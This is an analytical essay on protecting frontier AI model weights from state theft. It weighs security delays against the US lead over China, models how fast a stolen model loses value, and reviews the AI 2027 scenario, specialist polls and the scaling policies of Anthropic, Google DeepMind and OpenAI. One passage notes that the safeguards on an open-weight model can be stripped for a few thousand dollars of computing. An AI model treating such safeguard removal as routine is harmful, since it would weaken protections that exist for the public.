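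The House committees' chairmen write that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month gap in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They report that in September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI, could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months is only slightly less than six, so the example illustrates the danger of such a short gap more than it shows that the gap has closed. It also suggests that in some fields, withholding a model from the general public doesn't hold rivals back for long, even though it makes distillation much harder.

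A single number for the gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show how the gap varies by skill. A Chinese model may match an American one on programming tests but be well behind on long, unfamiliar tasks. Distillation could add to this unevenness by improving performance on the kinds of question that both companies and testers like to ask, in which case the real gap is wider than the measured one. But a user who needs only one skill cares about the gap in that skill.

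These figures also compare released models, whereas a thief inside a campus might find one that nobody outside has seen. The lead between the newest models on each side is

L = measured gap + months the US developer waits before release − months the Chinese developer waits.

Suppose the measured gap between releases is seven months, American developers typically use a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and Chinese developers wait one month. The real lead is then ten months. These waiting times are invented, and actual ones vary greatly from model to model. A lead of five to seven months is a reasonable estimate for released models, and seven to ten months is plausible for the newest unreleased ones.

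### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

A rival that steals the newest American model catches up on the day of the theft. If the rival only runs the model, the American developer's lead then grows by about a month every month. The lead is back to its original size once the rival's own research produces an equally good model, and the stolen copy is then of no further use. If the original lead was ten months, this takes ten months, and the lead over the year after the theft is on average about 42% smaller than before it.

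The loss is much smaller if the model was already some months old. If a is its age in months when the thief copies it, and L is no more than 12, the average share of the lead lost over the following year is

k = (L − a)² / (24 × L).

The thief may also train a better model on the basis of the stolen one, in which case the leader recovers more slowly. Gan's model, in which the leader regains half of the lost ground in about six and a half months, gives an idea of how much more slowly. For a lead of ten months and a developer that waits four months before release, the two assumptions give these values:

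| When the thief copies the model | Time until the rival's own model matches it | k if the thief only runs it | k if the thief builds on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is finished | 10 months | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| On the day of its release | 6 months | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Three months after release | 3 months | 0.04 | 0.17 |

These values are well below the 0.8 in the starting example of the break-even rule. With that example's probabilities of theft, the value in the first row would justify a delay of about 1.8 to 2.5 months, and the value in the last row less than one month. Most of the benefit therefore comes from guarding a model in the months before its release. A developer that can afford strong protection at only one site should put it where it trains and first uses new models. It can run last year's model in an ordinary building, since the theft of that model would do it much less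 harm.

The averages assume a single theft. A spy with lasting access could copy each new model, and the leader would never recover its lead. The averages also cover a full year, but if one side plans to use its advantage in the first few weeks after the theft, the relevant value of k is the one for those weeks, which is close to 1. A stolen model that can automate AI research also wouldn't become outdated in the same way, because the thief could use it to develop its successor.

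### What a thief can do with too few chips

Running one copy of a stolen model doesn't take many chips. A two-terabyte file fits in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and perhaps 50 would leave enough working memory. An intelligence service could do a great deal of searching for software flaws with a few hundred. Serving millions of customers or training a successor takes tens of thousands, so a chip shortage makes a real difference to those uses.

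According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A thief could therefore run roughly seven copies of a stolen model there for every hundred that an American developer could run at Colossus 2. This compares only one site in each country, and the ratio between the two countries' total computing capacity could be very different.

The chip shortage also limits a rival's own models, however. A Chinese company that already serves customers could replace its own model with a stolen one on the same hardware, so the shortage would cancel out much of the gain only if the stolen model needed more computing power per answer. The limit could also change. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes legal and illegal ways in which China is building up its chip production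 and AI industry.

The thief's engineers might also have to adapt the model to run well on a different type of chip. Secrets like those Linwei Ding took, about the hardware and software of an AI supercomputer, could speed up this work for a thief who also had the weights.

If all these obstacles halved what a thief gained, k for a newly finished model would be about 0.2 to 0.3. Halving may overstate the obstacles for a large Chinese developer with its own data centers and understate them for a smaller state that wants to compete with American AI companies. The shortage offers almost no protection against a state that only wants to misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee report puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing, and a spy agency might not pay much more to do the same to a stolen American model.

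## Scenarios and forecasts of theft when AI automates AI research

A stolen model that only answers questions goes out of date within months, but one that can do AI research helps the thief build its successors. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow, which gives it something like a staff of researchers.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan borrowed, measures this effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many weeks of work on algorithms without AI a developer can do in one week with it. With a model that gives a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes 18 months of algorithmic progress in a year, and with one that gives a multiplier of 3, it makes 36. A thief with no such help before would therefore gain six extra months of algorithmic progress a year from stealing the first model and 24 from stealing the second. But better algorithms account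 for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which stealing a model doesn't provide.

Real developers have already started to see this effect. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. A thief who used the same models equally well would gain about eight months of progress a year compared with working without AI. But Chinese developers have AI research assistants of their own. If those already speed up their progress by a factor of 1.4 (an invented figure), the theft would add less than four months of progress a year.

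### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but does not report how often players in those exercises stole the model weights.

In early 2026 OpenBrain has only SL2 protection. Its security staff are highly capable, but the company mostly blocks them from adopting policies that could slow research. By the middle of the year it has reached SL3, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence thinks it may be able to steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its defenses. China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal. They wait until February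 2027 and steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. OpenBrain detects the transfer but doesn't stop it.

The timing of theft also matters for real campuses. A rival that sees a hardened site due to open in 2028 has a reason to steal the weights before then, so the developer needs some protection for them while it builds the site.

DeepCent takes about a month to get the stolen model running well. By August it is two months behind OpenBrain and working at half its pace, mainly for lack of chips. In half a year, OpenBrain's lead has dropped to roughly nothing and grown back to two months. If the lead would otherwise have stayed at six months, the theft removes about 83% of it on average over that half-year, close to the 0.8 in the starting example of the break-even rule. With a six-month lead and that example's probabilities of theft, the longest delay worth accepting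 would be 2.4 months. Besides the stolen weights, China gets information from a spy about the designs of OpenBrain's next two models.

A month of lead also represents more progress by then. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so being two months behind means missing almost three years of ordinary work on algorithms. In early 2026, being six months behind meant missing about nine months of it. A short lead is therefore well worth protecting, but a delay also sets a developer back further. Since each model helps to build the next, a developer that loses a month in 2026 may still be nearly a month behind in August 2027, when a month equals two years of ordinary work.

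In AI 2027, tighter security slows OpenBrain only a little. After the theft, the company shuts most outside connections but keeps the fast links between the data centers that train its models, because slowing those would hold up research too much. By May it has closed enough high-bandwidth links that a similar theft of the newest model, a file of about ten terabytes, would take over three months. A footnote calls the penalty to progress "relatively low". New clearance rules push out some foreigners and people with suspect political views, but this hurts OpenBrain only somewhat because AI does so much of the work.

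These drawbacks are the writers' guesses. Losing staff probably matters less once AI does most of the research, but waiting for approvals matters more. The delay from limiting outgoing data also depends on the file's size. If a thief could use a compressed one-terabyte copy, stealing it would take about nine days instead of three months.

Nobody in the story delays an American campus for security. The only site built to be secure is Chinese. It is a zone beside a nuclear power plant, with a huge data center and protected homes and offices for researchers. This security helps when the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious immediate damage because DeepCent has cut the site off from outside networks.

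A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is consistent, and writing one requires deciding details that a general argument leaves vague, such as whether the thief has enough chips. It can't show how probable the chain is. If a scenario has six steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is only 26%. The writers describe their scenario as one of many possible futures.

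The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a variant of the first story with three leading American companies. DeepCent, more than six months behind, again steals Agent-2. The companies accept the government's extra security requirements but keep racing, because any company that slowed down would lose to the other two. This matches Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons, but the scenario comes from the same group as the first, so it adds little independent support.

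### What the security supplement assumes

The scenario's security levels come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's writers. It rates the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets separately. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing them in under two months. OpenBrain moves from SL2 to SL3 during 2026, then reaches SL4 by August 2027 and SL5 that December.

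Dean assumes that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, even with AI models that are superhuman at computer security. Harris and Harris's expert expected SL4 alone to take 1.5 to 2 years. AI models might write and check security software very quickly, but they can't do much to speed up construction or chip manufacturing, so Dean's 12 months are more believable for networks and staff than for a campus.

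Dean expects China to reach SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because its project is mostly in one zone while American data centers are scattered. This is another reason to keep the newest model at one well-protected campus.

Secrets are harder to protect than weights. Dean counts secrets as exposed if a thief can get one kilobyte of the month's most important ideas, while the threshold for weights is about two terabytes a month. Dean describes the second figure as around a million times larger, but it is about two billion times larger. About 2,000 OpenBrain employees have broad access to such ideas at the end of 2026, and Dean guesses that 20 of them are leaking. A year later, automation lets the company limit access to 100 people, which removes the last leak.

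### What security specialists predicted

Dean partly relied on two anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 participants responded to these statements:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure or strong incentives, and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
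| If AI security became the government's top defense priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole development effort would take under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The first result is the most direct evidence here that specialists expect theft, but it is limited. Agreeing that theft will "most likely" happen means only that a person puts the probability above 50%. The statement covers the theft of any frontier model, even an old one, from any American company. Attendees of an AI security workshop also probably worry about theft more than most engineers do.

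In January 2025, ten participants in a second session estimated a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate for the scenario because AI progress and government involvement are so rapid in it. Even the original 41.5% now looks high, since 2028 is 13 months away and the SL5 standard is still an early draft.

The same ten people gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a theft in 2027 within a month, and a 51% chance that a government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after screening. If they are right, a developer could spend months building a protected campus and still have a spy inside it, so rules such as requiring two people to be present would be as important as physical defenses.

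### Forecast dates and construction dates

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A typical American campus that breaks ground in December 2026 would open around December 2028. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI can take over AI research.

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They think China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training one, and maybe its weights, if developers train it soon.

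Others allow more time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues against a sudden takeoff from self-improving AI. Someone convinced by this argument might expect automated research in, say, 2035.

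AI 2027 says that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times more slowly than in its story, which would delay the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher from August 2027 to around early 2030.

The table compares these dates with the timeline of a campus that opens in December 2028. In the third column, SL5 protection is working on opening day. In the fourth, it starts a year later, at the end of the task force's target period.

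| Forecast | AI takes over AI research | SL5 from December 2028 | SL5 from December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | During 2027 | One to two years late | Two to three years late |
| Patel | By about late 2028 | Just in time at best | At least a year late |
| AI 2027 at a fifth of the speed | Around early 2030 | About a year early | Just in time |
| Skeptic's date (illustrative) | 2035 | Six years early | Five years early |

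If the first row is right, no campus started now can be secured in time to protect the first automated researcher. A developer that built as fast as SpaceX did at Colossus 2 could open a campus in August 2027, but it would be able to run the model long before its security was good enough to protect it. The useful measures would be those a developer can apply to existing sites, such as limiting outgoing bandwidth and giving fewer people access. Delaying a new campus would protect only later models.

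Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Their main reason is that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, but a pause would also give builders more time. If the automated researcher would otherwise arrive in December 2027, a 12-month pause would bring the first row level with a campus that opens fully protected.

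Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that America shouldn't let its developers advance the frontier until they can resist state hackers. Harjas points out that in July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. That is good evidence of weak ordinary security, although getting into two accounts is much easier than copying the weights. The larger problem with the proposal is the length of the wait, because SL5 is at least 13 months away and the American lead is probably seven to ten months. Gan's model suggests that a rival would need longer than that to close the gap, but a wait until 2029 could still use up the whole lead unless China also stopped.

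If the slow forecasts are right, a builder can spread out the expense of security. If a campus opens in December 2028, the owner could wait to install more secure chips until the first ones are replaced after four years, in late 2032, which is still well before 2035. The owner could delay the strictest rules on how staff work even longer, which would avoid years of slower research.

Builders can't safely plan around one forecast, because forecasts change faster than campuses can be built. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was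 already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had expected five months after that. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

The break-even rule can account for this uncertainty. If a builder thinks there is a 40% chance that protection will be ready before the first theft that matters, protection in the starting example lowers the probability of theft from 0.6 to only 0.44 on average. The longest delay worth accepting then falls from 3.0 months to 1.6. This calculation assigns no value to late protection, which is too pessimistic unless stealing the first automated researcher decides the race.

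## What AI companies promise when security conflicts with speed

Some frontier developers have tied their security promises to the point at which AI takes over AI research, which is the event these forecasts try to date. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities and the protection the company thinks they require, so it also shows how much speed the company says it would give up. It is weaker evidence of what the company will do, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's policy is the most informative because Anthropic has rewritten it several times as it came closer to having to keep its most demanding promises.

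### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

The 2023 policy sorted protection into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, describe how the exceptions to this promise grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let it do so whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

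Anthropic put that exception in a footnote, and the main text sounded unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The second version of the policy applied the rule even to storing a model, which matters here because a thief can copy weights that nobody is using.

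In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of protection, ASL-3, and narrowed the security part of that standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that too few employees could steal the weights to change the risk much. With this change, ASL-3 promised less than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop disloyal employees as well as criminal syndicates.

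Anthropic's promised protection against states was tied to ASL-4, which it never clearly defined, and it dropped the promise before having to keep it. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, removed the language about pausing and moved SL4 into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future protection and reserve the right to lower it if competitors did less, but now starts from weaker protection and will add to it if competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead.

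### What the current version asks for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It recommends roughly SL4 for developers whose models could replace the scarce experts needed to invent new chemical or biological weapons, and for developers that have largely automated AI research.

A developer reaches the research threshold if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. At double the rate, a developer makes two years of progress in one. If it normally multiplies its effective computing power by nine in a year (three times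 more hardware and three times better methods), it would instead multiply it by about 81.

At that point, Anthropic thinks, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that no one, even with the backing of a leading state, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. Anthropic says this would "likely" mean SL4. But SL4 doesn't quite meet that standard, since a model that can do AI research seems an obvious target for the top-priority operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic also asks for controls on the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, which reverses the 2025 exclusion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomed both the insider controls and the reference to SL4.

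The recommended security level also depends on diplomacy. Developers would have to protect their weights against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but not against other members. If China joined such a regime, an American developer could need less protection. Building a campus for that lower level is risky, because an agreement can collapse in a week and shielded walls take longer to add.

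Anthropic promises much less for itself. It will run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats, and publish its findings for outside review. It could keep all of these promises even if a foreign intelligence service copied its model weights. The security projects were under way by April 2026. Anthropic lists other goals in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

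Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so Anthropic is unlikely to get that evidence. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If there were four such competitors and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 24% chance of getting it about all four, even if all four were careful.

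These promises also depend on a company's lead over its competitors, while theft by China would threaten the United States' lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI could be level with each other and eight months ahead of China. Anthropic would then have no lead under its policy, and neither company would have promised to slow down to protect the US lead.

### The threshold arrives

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, the company had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true because the assessment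 concerned a single model, while the statement to investors concerned the company's research as a whole.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had passed the threshold earlier, by July 15. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

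By Anthropic's own forecast, the condition under which it thinks the industry needs about SL4 now holds, but this has not triggered a pause. The company says it is evaluating the implications and will report more. Under the older policy, the same announcement would have had much more serious consequences for the company, which helps explain why Anthropic changed the policy nine months earlier.

### Karnofsky's case against pausing alone

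Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended the new policy on the day of its release in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds for state-level protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by offering models only in very limited settings.

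This fits the estimate for SL4 from Harris and Harris's expert. But Karnofsky is judging whether a whole company can become secure while it keeps growing and serving customers everywhere. A company could protect its newest model at one site much sooner, and most of the loss from a theft comes in the months before release. One commenter under the post suggested keeping advanced research on protected servers and serving the public from ordinary ones. Another replied that a developer would first have to build new infrastructure, which would halt its frontier training for months, if not years. Neither gave figures. The delay to training depends mainly on whether the developer keeps using its existing sites while it builds the protected one.

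Karnofsky also argues that it would do no good if one company paused by itself. Some companies close behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and hire. The company that paused would also lose influence, because an offer of a truce is more credible from a leader than from a company that is already losing.

Karnofsky also does not expect a pause to work as an alarm, because of what he calls a grey zone. A developer can lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position since May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological weapons risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause in such conditions looks like a false alarm.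 The argument is weaker for theft than for biological weapons. Most specialists in the workshop poll that Dean used expected a state to steal frontier weights, and US agencies have publicly condemned distillation by Chinese companies, so a developer that slowed down for security could point to a threat many officials already believe in.

Karnofsky says the old policy also distorted Anthropic's own judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced a very damaging pause with little public benefit, so staff felt great pressure to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. The November announcement gives his argument some support, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer required it to stop. But this is one case, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things.

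He also has doubts about the goal. Anthropic's ASL-3 effort went mostly into limiting outgoing data. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that concentrating on weights led the company to neglect dull, general improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. The recorded thefts are consistent with this concern. He wants companies to set ambitious but achievable goals, and compares this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

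### Replies from critics and GovAI

In the angriest reply to Karnofsky's post, a commenter said that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that a commitment the company can drop when it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment, and that rewriting the policy broke a promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier assurances the commenter quoted, answered that the policy had been clear about when the company would pause and that its benefits had always depended on governments turning such policies into law. He now considers such laws extremely unlikely, so he accepts the move toward transparency.

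The same critic had argued for years that no AI company could become secure against states without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change its policy before it had to try. Anthropic staff mostly dismissed this, and the critic thinks their confidence did wider damage. In the critic's view, people who wanted the United States to beat China assumed that leading developers would protect their weights because Anthropic had committed to it, and some would have chosen a different strategy had they known otherwise. This complaint matters most for anyone weighing speed against security, because the case for racing depends on the winner keeping what it builds. People believed the winner would partly because of Anthropic's promise, which Anthropic has since withdrawn.

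Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They compare three options for the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much its models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. They had never thought a pause likely.

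Williams and Freund still list several drawbacks. Shipping a model without adequate protection now damages a company's reputation less than it used to. Other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything more in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund think the company could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its security goals.

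Karnofsky shows that Anthropic couldn't sensibly promise that no state will be able to steal its weights by a date it doesn't control. The suggested promise, to spend a fixed amount or finish a particular piece of work, answers much of his argument because it doesn't depend on that result or that date.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The other two leading American developers faced the same choice in 2025 and also avoided unconditional commitments. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly at SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. The company presented the framework's measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google DeepMind was therefore treating protection against state theft as a shared duty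 a year before Anthropic did.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used the company's own security standards instead of RAND's levels. It required one set of controls for models with "High" capability. OpenAI had not yet worked out the protection for "Critical" capability, which included fully automated AI research, and promised to halt further development at that level until it had. OpenAI could lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to say so publicly and conclude that this did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival.

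| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for automated AI research | About SL4, as advice to the industry | About SL4, as advice to the industry | Not yet specified |
| Trigger | Models can replace all its researchers, or automation doubles the pace of progress | A model can automate any Google team that improves AI | A model can fully automate AI research |
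| Effect of competitors' behavior | Promises to delay only with a clear lead or if all rivals are careful | May not adopt the measures if others don't | May lower its safeguards, under conditions |

OpenAI's promise to halt had the firmest wording of the three, but it concerned a standard that didn't exist, so OpenAI could have kept the promise by writing a weak standard. Companies also revise these documents quickly (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 editions from Google DeepMind and OpenAI may not describe what they promise today.

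### What the policies mean for a building site

These documents contain very little about construction. The physical measures in Anthropic's 2024 plan for ASL-3 were searches for listening devices and intruders, and tests in which hired experts try to break in. Version 3.4 of the policy sets no requirements for shielded rooms, site selection or campus design. The limits on outgoing data are a network measure that a developer can add to a finished building. The policy therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would open a campus three months late for the sake of security.

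These promises suit software that engineers can install in weeks, but they fit buildings poorly because each framework requires protection only after a capability appears. If SL4 takes 18 to 24 months and a company starts when it declares the threshold met, as Anthropic did in November 2026, the protection arrives between May and November 2028. To have it ready by the announcement, the company would have had to start between November 2024 and May 2025. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that call for less demanding measures. A natural example would be a construction threshold, under which a developer could promise that any campus it orders from now on will have rooms suitable for SL4 or SL5, whatever its models can do when construction begins.

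A developer also rents much of its computing power, and its policy doesn't bind the companies it rents from. The building already existed when Anthropic took over the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May 2026, but a developer can ask for protected rooms in the contract for a new site. Anthropic's policy requires the officer who oversees it to check major contracts for consistency, but the policy doesn't promise state-level security, so the officer has no such requirement to enforce.

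### Does a collective problem excuse waiting?

Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, similar to what Aschenbrenner calls a tragedy of the commons. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but it does not support everything Anthropic uses it to justify.

The argument that one company's precautions do little unless others follow applies best to dangers that any developer's model can cause. If one company withholds a model that helps people build weapons and another releases an equally capable one, the public is hardly safer. Theft is different when one developer is ahead. Suppose the best American developer is nine months ahead of China, the second best is six months ahead, and Chinese spies can always steal from a company without state-level protection. If neither company protects itself, the country loses its whole lead. If only the leader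 does, the spies get the second company's model and the country keeps a three-month lead. If both do, it keeps all nine months. The leader's protection is therefore worth having even if nobody follows, as long as it sets the leader back by less than three months. But two thirds of the benefit depends on the second company, which is a strong reason for a rule that covers both.

The argument also justifies skipping only those security measures that would put a company behind its rivals. Protected rooms that builders can finish while a campus waits for power add cost but no delay, and the cost is a small competitive handicap for a company that plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on campuses. None of the reasons for refusing a pause explains why a developer shouldn't promise to build such rooms.

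Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the problem differently, in a way that affects the remedy. Anthropic's policy treats it as a collective action problem, and its two promises to delay make sense if rivals would be careful as long as others were too. But if every company made those promises, they could all keep them whether they all protected their weights or none did. Karnofsky doesn't think the race is a coordination problem, because he believes some rivals would speed up whatever the others did. If he is right, the problem needs an enforced rule rather than conditional promises among companies. Both lines of reasoning point toward asking for a common rule.

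Williams and Freund wrote in March that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since conceded that the measures sought by safety advocates, including Anthropic, are not enough. In June 2026, he called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that all frontier developers secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defenses regularly and share the details with a government agency on request. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and asked for laws to limit the speed of AI development, though he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

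Anthropic no longer uses the collective problem only as a reason to wait, but its requests are still vaguer than the measures it says are necessary. The security proposal mentions well-resourced state attackers but doesn't specify a level such as SL4, and security is not one of the five principles Amodei wants in a law. A limit on speed would help indirectly by giving builders more time before the most dangerous models arrive.

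A rule that applied to all American AI companies would remove their fear of losing to American rivals, but the country would still fear losing to China. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports.

Companies can also make such a rule more or less likely. Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require something developers already do than something nobody has tried, and that officials care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry down. No frontier developer has published what a campus built for state-level security costs or how much later it opens. While developers wait for a rule, legislators have no working example to base one on. If one developer built a single protected hall on its next campus and published the cost and delay, it would bear a small part of the burden alone, but it would make it easier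 for governments to impose the rest on all developers.

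## What governments ask in return for faster construction

Governments control much of what a campus builder waits for, including permits, public land, cheap loans and, under emergency laws, whose equipment order a factory fills first. They can offer to shorten the wait for developers that meet a security standard. A company that took the offer could protect its weights without falling behind its rivals. In the talk *Compute in America*, Arnab Datta (2025) says that if the government can speed up energy for data centers, it can require adequate security in return.

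### The Institute for Progress's version

The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Datta works, published a detailed plan for this exchange in early 2025. IFP wants the federal government to set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies would get several kinds of help to quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. The zones might be on federal land, near existing nuclear plants, or at retiring coal plants that already have grid connections.

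- Permits: agencies would exempt suitable projects from lengthy reviews under NEPA, the law that makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they approve something.
- Equipment: the president would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over industry for national defense, to put data centers' orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'.
- Finance: the government would lend money or promise to buy power, and release some energy loans before all the reviews were complete.
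- Coordination: one senior official would find sites and deal with all the agencies involved.

Building an energy project on federal land automatically triggers a NEPA review, which a project on private land can often avoid if it takes no federal money. The government therefore has to speed up the review to make its land attractive to developers who want to build quickly.

In return, IFP would require the companies that build, operate and use a campus to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. Including users matters because developers rent much of their computing power, and a campus owner's security commitments do not bind the tenant's employees who handle the model weights.

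IFP's list of standards includes the strictest level of the Pentagon's contractor certification, the strictest federal baseline for cloud services, and several NIST standards for software and encryption hardware. Many of these standards protect sensitive but unclassified government data, and IFP acknowledges that the list is not a complete set of measures for AI data centers. A company could probably meet all of them and still fall short of SL4.

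The people who check the work would therefore matter more than the list. IFP wants a government red team to run regular test attacks on the campuses, using the most sophisticated known methods, to find weaknesses. The Pentagon, NSA, CIA, FBI and other agencies would contribute, and would also help screen staff, track shipments and inspect equipment before it enters the building. IFP wants their help because it thinks private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the best attackers.

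If government agencies take a year to screen a campus's engineers, the developer may lose the time it gained from a faster permit. IFP asks for "timely" screening, which would require more agency staff as well as a new rule.

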